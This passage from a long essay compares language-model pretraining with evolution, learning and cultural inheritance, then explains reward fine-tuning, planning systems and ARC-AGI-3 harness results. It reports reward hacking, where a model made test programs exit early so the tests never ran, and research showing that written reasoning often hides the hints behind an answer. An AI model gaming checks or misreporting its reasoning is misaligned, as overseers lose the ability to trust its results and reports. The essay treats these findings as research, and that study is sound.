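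Pretraining has no such limit. One version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each. Anyone who copies the model copies the final value of every weight.

| | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| A few thousand lines of code for training a network | Under 0.001 GB |
| Human genome | 0.75 GB |
| Weights of Llama 3 (70 billion) | 140 GB |
| One bit for each synapse in the neocortex | 12,500 GB |

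These are capacities, which may be much larger than the information they hold. Byrnes later added that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. Engineers can often round a model's weights to 4 bits with little loss, which would reduce the 140 GB to 35. But much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain, and it is hard to see how any such correction could make room in the genome for most of what an adult knows. Evolution specifies a learner, while pretraining sets the final connections. The zebra is consistent with this, because a fairly short set of wiring rules might produce a gait, but no short set could contain the geography of France.

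Ordinary pretraining has no similar compression step, but a closer imitation of evolution would. In one of the methods that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes for this, a small "genomic" network determines all the weights of a larger one. Each unit of the large network has a short label. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight between them, much as molecules on the surface of nerve cells help to determine which cells connect. A layer that joins 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, but a genomic network with 5,000 weights of its own could generate them all. The small network can't store a million unrelated numbers, so it has to find regularities, and these may carry over to new tasks.

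In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel argued that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining does two unrelated things: the network picks up facts, and it develops general procedures such as in-context learning. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts and that this holds them back, so he would like to remove some of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

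There is some evidence that a network's general skills can be separated from its factual knowledge. In 2020 Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained networks on music or computer code, froze everything except the part that represents individual words, and then trained that part on Spanish. These networks predicted Spanish better than networks first trained on random data. Those trained on music can't have learned Spanish words from piano pieces, so they must have learned something more general about sequences. But the networks were small, and the experiment does not show that a large model would still reason well with most of its facts removed.

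If pretraining corresponds to evolution, in-context learning corresponds to what an animal learns during its life. Patel offered a calculation that seems to support this. Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), or 0.07 bits of weight storage per token. When the finished model reads a prompt, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. The difference is real but smaller than these figures suggest. Picking out one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes only 17 bits, so most of the 320 kilobytes must hold the results of the model's own calculations rather than new information.

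### One step of gradient descent and one step of selection

Evolution and pretraining also differ in how they find improvements. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, its error is

*L* = (*w* − 3)²

and *w* is currently 1, so the error is 4. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the error, which is 2(*w* − 3) = −4. The negative sign means that a larger *w* would reduce the error. With *η* = 0.1, the step is

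*w* ← 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4

and the error falls to 2.56.

Selection doesn't use the slope. It needs some variants of *w*, for example 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4, and a score for each. Their errors are 5.29, 4.41, 3.24 and 2.56. If only the best one survives, *w* again becomes 1.4, but the process also produced and discarded three other values. Its one advantage is that it works even when nobody can write down a formula for the error, as with the survival of a zebra.

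A small random change to a model with one weight has an even chance of reducing the error, but in a model with 70 billion weights almost every random change is nearly useless because its effects on the error mostly cancel out. For a small step of fixed length among *n* weights, a random direction that helps typically reduces the error by about 1/√*n* as much as the gradient direction would, or about 1/265,000 as much here. The best of a million random steps would still achieve only about 1/54,000 as much. Computing the gradient takes only about three times as much work as computing the error once.

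A population can use its variants better than this, because every survivor contributes to the next generation and not just the best one. Suppose that in a very large population the values of *w* form a bell curve around 1 with a variance of 0.01, and that each individual leaves offspring in proportion to *e*^(−*L*). The average in the next generation is then

(1 + 6 × 0.01) / (1 + 2 × 0.01) ≈ 1.039

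A gradient step with *η* = 0.01 would give 1.04. When the variance is small, selection moves the population's average almost exactly as gradient descent would, with the variance corresponding to *η*.

People who compare training with evolution can reasonably cite this result if their argument depends only on where the process ends up. It doesn't show that the two processes work alike. The population found the slope because some of its members left fewer offspring, whereas the training program calculated it, so pretraining is instructive learning in this respect. Training does involve chance, in the initial weights and the order of the texts, but the program does not try several sets of weights or orderings and keep the best.

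### A training run as a lifetime

Byrnes proposes a different comparison:

| In people | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the network |
| Learning during life | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network |

The table leaves out evolution because engineers have taken its place. Comparing engineers to evolution fits the sizes better, since the genome and the code are both small compared with what they produce. It also fits how researchers work, which is by trying out designs for networks and training methods and keeping the ones that succeed. They often use small models to choose settings for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that had used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computation.

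Byrnes doubts that automated search will replace this work. He thinks search is best at producing programs that run quickly and are too complicated for people to design, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few general principles and can take weeks to run.

Commenters on Byrnes's essay objected that researchers had already used evolutionary search to find learning algorithms. One such search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each prediction of reward using the next one. Byrnes replied that people had designed nearly all of that system, including a list of candidates they knew contained good answers. By his calculation, the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, while the weights of Llama 3 hold about a trillion.

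A harder objection for Byrnes to answer is that GPT-3 learns from examples in its prompt, an ability that gradient descent produced without anyone designing it. Byrnes accepts that this is learning of a sort, but argues that the model can't keep extending its knowledge without further training. He also expects pretraining to be bad at producing learners, because the more a network already knows, the less it gains from being able to learn. Evolution didn't have this problem because a genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so a brain has to learn most of what it knows.

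Byrnes's point about incentives is good, but it applies only partly to ordinary text. Learning from the earlier pages of a novel helps a network predict an invented name however much it already knows, so pretraining can encourage both knowing and learning.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope used the lifetime comparison to argue against the forecast of a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become far more capable and the methods for keeping them safe stop working. People who expect this point out that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to make human brains, which then transformed the world in a few thousand. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope answers that this jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Through most of evolution, what an animal learned was lost when it died and only genetic changes carried over, but culture let people pass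 on what they learned.

Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one in 10,000 of the things people learn reaches the next generation, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The estimate assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, which nobody has measured. But the conclusion would hold even if that assumption were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

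A language model's training keeps its results from one step to the next, so there is no comparable waste of learning to eliminate. Pope thinks progress could still become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research, but he denies that human prehistory is evidence for this.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that this standard is too strict. He argued that we would have to give up most comparisons with the past if we ignored every historical case whose mechanism we understood and which did not apply directly to AI. Mowshowitz is right that a case can be informative without matching in every detail. Evolution still shows that a slow process can produce a much faster learner, and the bandit networks are an example in machines. But anyone who predicts the *size* of a jump from human history needs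 a counterpart in AI to the learning that was once lost when each individual died, and Mowshowitz does not identify one. Pope, however, overstates the obstacle, since chimpanzees and bees pass on some of what they learn.

Pope's distinction also changes how to interpret a popular example. People inherited a taste for sugar because it was valuable to their ancestors, and now they eat too much ice cream. Some writers treat this as a system that behaved well in training and badly in use. Pope instead treats an ancient person and a modern one as separate training runs, with similar starting conditions but different experiences. A language model given an unfamiliar question is in a different situation because its training is already over.

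In later comments on Pope's essay, one reader asked whether the long chains of reasoning that newer models write before answering bring back evolution's two levels. Another replied that training can adjust the weights based on the content of that reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot put what an animal saw into its offspring's genes.

The comparison between pretraining and an animal's lifetime of learning is weakest in the kind of experience each involves. An animal acts and finds out what happens, while a network in pretraining receives texts in an order it cannot influence, and its training program corrects it at every word. Even Karpathy, who defends pretraining, says that animals practically never learn this way. They may watch a demonstration, but nobody forces their muscles through the right movements. Thorndike tried this with a cat's paw, but it failed to teach the cat.

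### Inheriting what people wrote

Pretraining text consists largely of what people had already found out. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and the psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in 2023 that language models are best understood as *cultural technologies*, which help people pass on what others have learned, whereas children search for the truth about the world. To show the difference, they asked children, adults and language models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is the most similar to a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the object that would work, and the models did so less often. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show what later models can do.

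In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues extended the argument to society. They argue that large models mainly let people use information that others have accumulated, so whether the models are becoming intelligent agents is the wrong question. They compare the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, although no single person knows all of it.

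Many inventions affect culture, so one of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, defined cultural technology more narrowly. Ideas have to take some outward form, such as speech or a drawing, to get from one mind to another. Shalizi (2025) calls a technology specifically cultural if it changes that process, as printing and sound recording did. He considers language models a new form of information retrieval more than a kind of mind. He and the political scientist Henry Farrell kept to this view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

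Cultural inheritance explains where a model's knowledge comes from better than evolution or learning does. It is also the only one of the three comparisons that sensibly explains who suffered from the errors behind that knowledge. Neither a model nor the engineers who trained it had to eat poisonous mushrooms for the model to tell its users which ones to avoid, because other people had already found out and written it down.

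But the view confuses what a thing is for with how it works. A pretrained network passes on culture, as a printing press does, but unlike the press it can also learn. It can work out the rule behind a few invented examples, which is hard to describe as retrieval. Schoolteachers pass on culture too, and they are agents. Whether a model can act on goals of its own depends on its mechanism and its later training, so its role in society can't tell us whether it does.

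Pretraining also resembles human cultural inheritance only loosely. Children choose whom to copy, and often see whether what they copy works. A network in pretraining is more like the copiers in Rogers's model, who imitate anyone and check nothing, although the companies that train models do filter the text beforehand. Rogers's population stopped gaining when too many copiers copied other copiers. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found something similar when they trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. The models' output lost rare material first, and then its quality fell.

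### A test by text

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, thinks that imitation is the wrong foundation. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel from September 2025, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he does not count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction has no effect on what comes next. He also argued that a language model has no *ground truth*, because nothing in its setup defines the right thing to say, whereas a reinforcement learner can discover that an action was wrong when no reward follows.

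Patel later answered, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that imitation is really reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. We can check how far this is true. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next in the text. Pretraining moves the weights in the direction that increases log *p* fastest. Now imagine a learner that has to guess a word and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 otherwise. Under the simplest reinforcement rule, its average change is

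*p* × (the change that pretraining would make)

so the direction is the same. But if *p* is 1 in 1,000, the guesser learns nothing from 999 guesses out of 1,000, while pretraining provides the answer every time. Patel's description fits the direction of the learning but leaves out the search, and the search is what makes reinforcement learning a form of generate and test.

Sutton's contrast between words and the world is also too sharp, because some text records the results of actions. If a page shows a computer program followed by its output, a model can predict the output only by working out what the program does. Similarly, a laboratory notebook records experiments and their results. In such cases, predicting what a person wrote also means predicting what happened, even though the model did not choose the experiment.

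In Campbell's terms, the text is a vicarious selector, and it works well only where writers checked what they wrote instead of repeating one another. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans showed the effect of repeated errors in 2021 with 817 questions that invite a popular misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. A larger model imitates people more accurately, including their mistakes. Sutton is therefore right that pretraining does not test whether a statement is true, though the text contains the results of many tests that people made.

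### Culture first, reward afterwards

Language models reverse the order of Dennett's creatures, which learn from reward before they acquire language. A model first absorbs a large part of what people have written, and reward usually adjusts it later, in fine-tuning.

Sutton thinks this is the wrong way round. He told Patel that infants spend their first months moving their hands and eyes with nobody to copy, and that language is a "small veneer" on abilities that people share with squirrels. Patel mentioned Arctic seal hunting, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses as an example of a skill with too many steps for anyone to work out alone. Sutton agreed that people have to imitate their elders to learn it, but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error.

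Engineers had a practical reason for reversing the order. Karpathy recalls an early OpenAI project to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and hardly ever got a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Researchers now build such agents on top of a language model.

Suppose a longer version of the food source example takes 20 steps, with four options at each step, and only one sequence earns a reward. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. One that has read about similar tasks and gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 87 attempts. The second learner can then improve from reward, which the first will probably never receive.

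The strongest evidence for Sutton's view comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human games, and its successor, AlphaZero, beat it after learning only by playing against itself. Sutton expects language models to be surpassed in the same way once systems can learn from experience on a large scale. Karpathy replies that Go is a small, closed world where a program can play millions of games and always find out who won, which it can't do with a task like starting a company.

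Starting with culture also has a disadvantage. A person who hears that a mushroom is poisonous already knows what feeling sick is like, and can compare other people's advice with their own body's signals. Karpathy notes in *The space of minds* (2025) that animal minds developed under constant pressure to keep a body alive in a dangerous world. A network in pretraining has no inborn reinforcers. It learns the word "pain" from how people use it, and it learns good and bad advice by the same process, tested only by how well it helps predict the text. Engineers add other tests after pretraining by choosing what to reward.

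The reversal is only partial. Dennett's tower doesn't describe the order in which an individual acquires abilities. Children hear speech from birth, and the two-step task showed that words can come before planning in people too. The people who wrote the training text also had bodies, habits and plans, so reward and the dangers of the world had shaped the knowledge in that text before the model learned it.

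### Telling the readings apart

The three comparisons lead to different expectations about what happens when researchers change the text, or continue the training.

| Pretraining as | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The lasting product is an ability to learn, which survives the loss of many facts and can come from very different texts | Models that lose their facts also become poor learners |
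| Learning within a life | Further training adds to what the model knows, as reading does for an adult | New training regularly damages old knowledge |
| Cultural inheritance | The model's strengths and errors follow what people wrote, whether or not it is true | A model with no training beyond text reliably corrects its sources or solves problems unlike any they contain |

The networks that learned Spanish more easily after training on music support the comparison with evolution, and the questions about popular misconceptions support the comparison with cultural inheritance. The comparison with learning is the weakest, because neural networks have long tended to lose old skills when they are trained on new material. People forget too, but learning Spanish does not usually make them worse at arithmetic.

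These results do not rule out any of the comparisons, because one training run can produce both an ability to learn and a store of inherited beliefs. Researchers could separate the two more cleanly by training several models, each on a different set of books about an invented world. The sets would share the same grammar and style but differ in their facts, and in some sets most authors would repeat a claim that a few careful records contradict. If all the models learned equally fast from new examples, that ability would not depend on which facts they had absorbed. If the models trained on the disputed claim repeated it even when the answer to a question depended on the careful records, they would have inherited their authors' beliefs without the means of checking them.

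## Learning from reward and testing before acting in language models, 2022 to now

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Engineers therefore fine-tune it to be useful, either by training it on examples or by rewarding its outputs. Only the second method resembles how a Skinnerian creature learns.

InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, combined the two. People first wrote good answers to thousands of requests, and GPT-3 learned to predict those answers word by word. This step continues pretraining on a smaller and better set of texts, so it is just as instructive. The model then wrote several answers to each request, people ranked them, and a second network, called a *reward model*, learned to predict the rankings. Further training made the model more likely to produce answers that the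 reward model scored highly. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A reward model is one of Campbell's vicarious selectors because it stands in for a person's judgement, and it can be wrong. Some questions don't need a reward model, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution.

### One step of learning from reward

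*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known example of this kind of training. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several answers to the same question.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are both, so the answer is 47. The model writes four answers, and a program gives 1 point for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The *advantage* of answer *i* is

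*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where *r*ᵢ is its reward. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | What the model did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Counted the 6 shared numbers twice | 0 | −0.58 |
| 47 | Subtracted them once | 1 | +1.73 |
| 53 | Counted them twice | 0 | −0.58 |
| 41 | Subtracted them twice | 0 | −0.58 |

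The training program then adjusts the weights to make the correct line of reasoning more likely and the first, third and last less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The full formula also limits the size of the change. For example, it can remove any benefit from making an answer more than 1.2 times as likely as it was when the model wrote it, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

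Whatever does better than average becomes more common, as in the replicator equation. Rare successes count for more. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58. If all four had been wrong, there would have been no differences to learn from.

The answers are generated and tested, but gradient descent still changes the weights. The method also credits a whole answer at once, so a pointless detour in a successful answer becomes more likely along with the steps that mattered. Similarly, if one of Thorndike's cats happened to turn around before pulling the loop, it could become more likely to turn around the next time.

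### DeepSeek-R1 before and after

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reward alone, starting from a pretrained model that had seen no examples of good answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked the final results or ran the code the model had written, and gave a further reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. In 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model produced about 5.3 million answers.

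During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it more often checked its steps, tried other approaches and wrote "wait" before going back over something. DeepSeek had rewarded only the result and the format, and the company presents these habits as strategies the model developed for itself.

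R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the reward did not penalize. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes how DeepSeek alternated between imitation and reward to train the final model, DeepSeek-R1. The model first imitated a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. DeepSeek then trained it with reward, including a bonus for staying in one language, although this bonus slightly lowered performance. Next, the model wrote many candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept the best and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples for another stage of imitation. The last stage used reward again.

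The 800,000 examples closely link the two methods. Learning to predict the examples is instructive learning, but an earlier generate-and-test process had selected many of them.

### Does reward create abilities or select among them?

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% might mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem.

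Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is right. They drew *n* answers to each problem, counted the *c* correct ones and calculated

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If one answer in four is right, for example, a random pair contains it half the time.

Training a language model on reward can raise its pass@1, the share of problems it solves in one attempt, but lower its pass@256, the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 60% of attempts but B on only one in 10,000. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model almost certainly solves A but has only about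 a 2.5% chance of solving B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

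The trained model was nearly three times as likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but it solved fewer of the problems when given 256 attempts. On an easier set, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 96.2% to 97.2% and then fell to 95.4%. On the 2024 AIME, another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems within the attempts allowed. Its untrained counterpart solved those 19 and four more.

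AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes on the hardest AIME problems. They found valid reasoning from the untrained model on five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model on four of six. Programming problems are a better check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. Of the roughly 50 programming problems for which they list individual results, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model solved 19 of those 20.

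They conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. They also measured how likely the untrained model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found that those answers were quite typical of its output. This measurement is weak evidence because it covers only two problems.

A model of the same size that had instead learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did clearly better than the untrained model at every number of attempts. Imitation, which is Gregorian learning in Dennett's terms, gave the model solutions that Skinnerian learning from reward had not produced.

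### A generator that is far from blind

Yue and colleagues attribute their result to how a language model generates candidates. A 100-token answer drawn from a vocabulary of 128,000 could take about 10⁵¹¹ forms, nearly all of them gibberish. A learner that started from random text would have almost nothing to learn from, like the early agents that clicked at random on web pages, so the search has to start from text that pretraining made likely.

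By the biologists' standard, the variation is therefore directed rather than blind, since a model assigns a high probability to a step in a proof partly because similar steps worked for the people whose proofs it learned from. Those people may have searched blindly, as Campbell would insist, but that concerns where the model's knowledge came from, not how the training works. Simon thought generate and test needs a selective generator like this to be efficient.

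Yue and colleagues call this starting knowledge a double-edged sword. The model seldom tries anything that pretraining made unlikely, and when it does, it usually produces nonsense and gets no reward. Its answers also become less varied as training continues. When the researchers raised the randomness of a trained model's output to match the original's, it recovered only part of the lost range. When they had a model write 32 answers to each question during training instead of 8, it kept a little more of its range. These results fit Campbell's remark that variation and preservation work against each other.

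But a model can learn to reach solutions that were out of reach at the start of training. Suppose a problem requires three unusual steps, and the model takes each with a probability of 1%. It will take all three about once in a million attempts, so a group of 16 answers will almost certainly contain no success. If easier problems first reward each step separately and raise its probability to 50%, the model will take all three once in eight attempts. A group of 16 then has an 88% chance of containing at least one success for training to reinforce. The easier problems have the same effect as the click at the food source.

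Later experiments are consistent with this. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model did well where the original failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, but on some mathematics tests the range of solvable problems still shrank. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what pretraining had covered. It reports that reward produced real gains only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of what the model could already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues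 that reward can extend a model's abilities if training follows a curriculum.

Yue and colleagues are probably right about the training they examined, which was fairly short and used one kind of problem, but their results do not show a fixed limit. They acknowledge that random text would contain every solution given enough attempts, so whether an ability was "already present" depends on how many attempts one allows. Natural selection, too, only makes some existing variants more common at each step, yet it produced eyes because each step changed which variants could arise next.

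### Programs that plan with a learned model

The clearest Popperian machines are not language models. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), plays games without a built-in simulator of their rules. It learns three functions:

1. One turns the current position into an internal state, a list of numbers.
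2. Another takes an internal state and a possible move, and predicts the next state and any immediate reward.
3. The last takes an internal state and estimates which moves are promising and how well the game will go from there.

Before each move in a board game, MuZero uses these functions to run 800 simulations of how the game might continue, mostly along the lines that look best so far. It then plays a move that did well in the simulations. It matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero is Popperian in the strict sense because it considers candidate moves within its search, predicts their consequences, and rejects those that do badly before it plays.

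DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a model that predicts how its surroundings change and what rewards will follow. It practises in short sequences imagined with this model, and a reinforcement learner improves its behaviour from the results. Bad actions can fail in the model during this practice, but when DreamerV3 has to act, it picks an action directly and doesn't look ahead. People in the two-step task may likewise use their knowledge to update stored values well before they choose. Collecting diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* requires a long series of steps, such as making the right tools, and DreamerV3 was the first program to do it from scratch, without human examples.

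### Does written reasoning test anything?

A language model that writes "this would fail, so I will try something else" appears to do what MuZero does. Sometimes such a model rejects an answer for a good reason. Yue and colleagues print an attempt by a model that had only been pretrained. Given counts of who owns which of four items among a town's 900 residents, the model had to find how many own all four. It set up an equation, got a negative number of residents, noted that this was impossible, and started again. After another failed attempt, it reached the correct answer, 73.

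That check was a real test, because a negative result rules out the equation. The model could do this before any training by reward, which supports the claim that R1-Zero's habit of checking came from pretraining. But the model missed two mistakes in its final calculation, where the result was plausible. It wrote 1,924 for a sum that comes to 2,024, and 805 for one that comes to 905. The two errors cancel out, so a program that scored only the final answer would have rewarded the whole response.

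The same network proposes and evaluates each step, so a gap in its knowledge can affect both. Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. A written plan is therefore not enough to establish that a model planned.

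Researchers can look inside the network instead, but finding information there doesn't show that the network uses it. In Millière and Buckner's analogy, someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

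In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

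This is strong evidence that the model chose an ending for the line and composed the line to reach it, although it had been trained only to produce the next token. It is weaker evidence of a Popperian test, because the experiment shows that the model had two candidates but not that it predicted how each line would turn out and rejected the worse one.

A planner also needs a model that makes correct predictions about things the planner has not tried. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. If it had learned something like Newton's law of gravity, it should have learned this new task easily and applied one law to every solar system. Instead, the formulas that best described its force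 predictions made no physical sense and differed from one set of solar systems to another.

Predicting the next position of an undisturbed planet, as the network does, does not require knowledge of forces. Kepler described the orbits well without knowing about gravity. But predicting what will happen if a rocket pushes an asteroid does require that knowledge, and a planner also has to predict the effects of interventions.

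| | What varies | What tests it | What is kept | Who pays for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | Nothing the model tries | Nothing, apart from any earlier choice of examples | Weights | Whoever made the examples, and users if the examples are bad |
| Fine-tuning by reward | The model's answers | A program or a reward model | Weights | Users, if the test is a poor one |
| MuZero before a move | Simulated moves | Its learned model, then the game | The chosen move | Nobody, for moves it rejects correctly |
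| A model writing out plans | Written proposals | The same network's judgement, sometimes helped by a real check | The text, until the context ends | Whoever relies on the result |

### The world or the scorer

An internal test can be accurate and still select the wrong actions if training rewarded something other than what people wanted. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model being trained to write code that passed a set of tests sometimes made the program exit early so that the tests never ran. The model discussed this trick in its written reasoning before using it.

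The planning succeeded in that the model correctly predicted what the scorer would do. The model was Popperian with respect to the scorer, much as an animal that seeks out saccharin correctly predicts a sweet taste but is mistaken about the food value.

DeepSeek took precautions against this. It did not use reward models for mathematics and programming, because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training. General helpfulness had no fixed answers, so DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier language model had judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek also kept the preferred responses about as long as the others, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour length. Even so, it used these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against this vicarious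 selector could lead to reward hacking and make its scores less reliable.

### Games that have to be learned by acting

Most of these tests give a model the whole problem at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player instead gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to find out what each action does by trying it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games.

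The score depends on how few actions the player needs. At the launch in March 2026, the standard for each game was the second-best of ten first-time human players. A level's score is the human's number of actions divided by the AI's, then squared, up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1%. Internal calculation does not count as an action. This scoring puts a Skinnerian player at a great disadvantage and favours one that learns the rules from a few actions and does the rest of its testing internally.

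Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. By July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored much higher in September, though its exact score depends on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories.

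OpenAI had pointed out the difference in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long.

| Games | Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
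|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Semi-private | Provider Adapter harness | – | 99.9% |
| Public | Official harness | 13.3% | – |
| Public | OpenAI's own, with reasoning kept and history summarised | 38.3% | – |

Many reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects them, because the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The 99.9% figure is still informative. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built around the test.

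The gap between the harnesses comes from what the model keeps from one move to the next, the third of the four questions. A Popperian creature would gain little from testing actions in its model of the world if it forgot that model after every action. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the Standard harness with the effort at maximum. Retaining earlier conclusions evidently helped more than thinking harder at each move.

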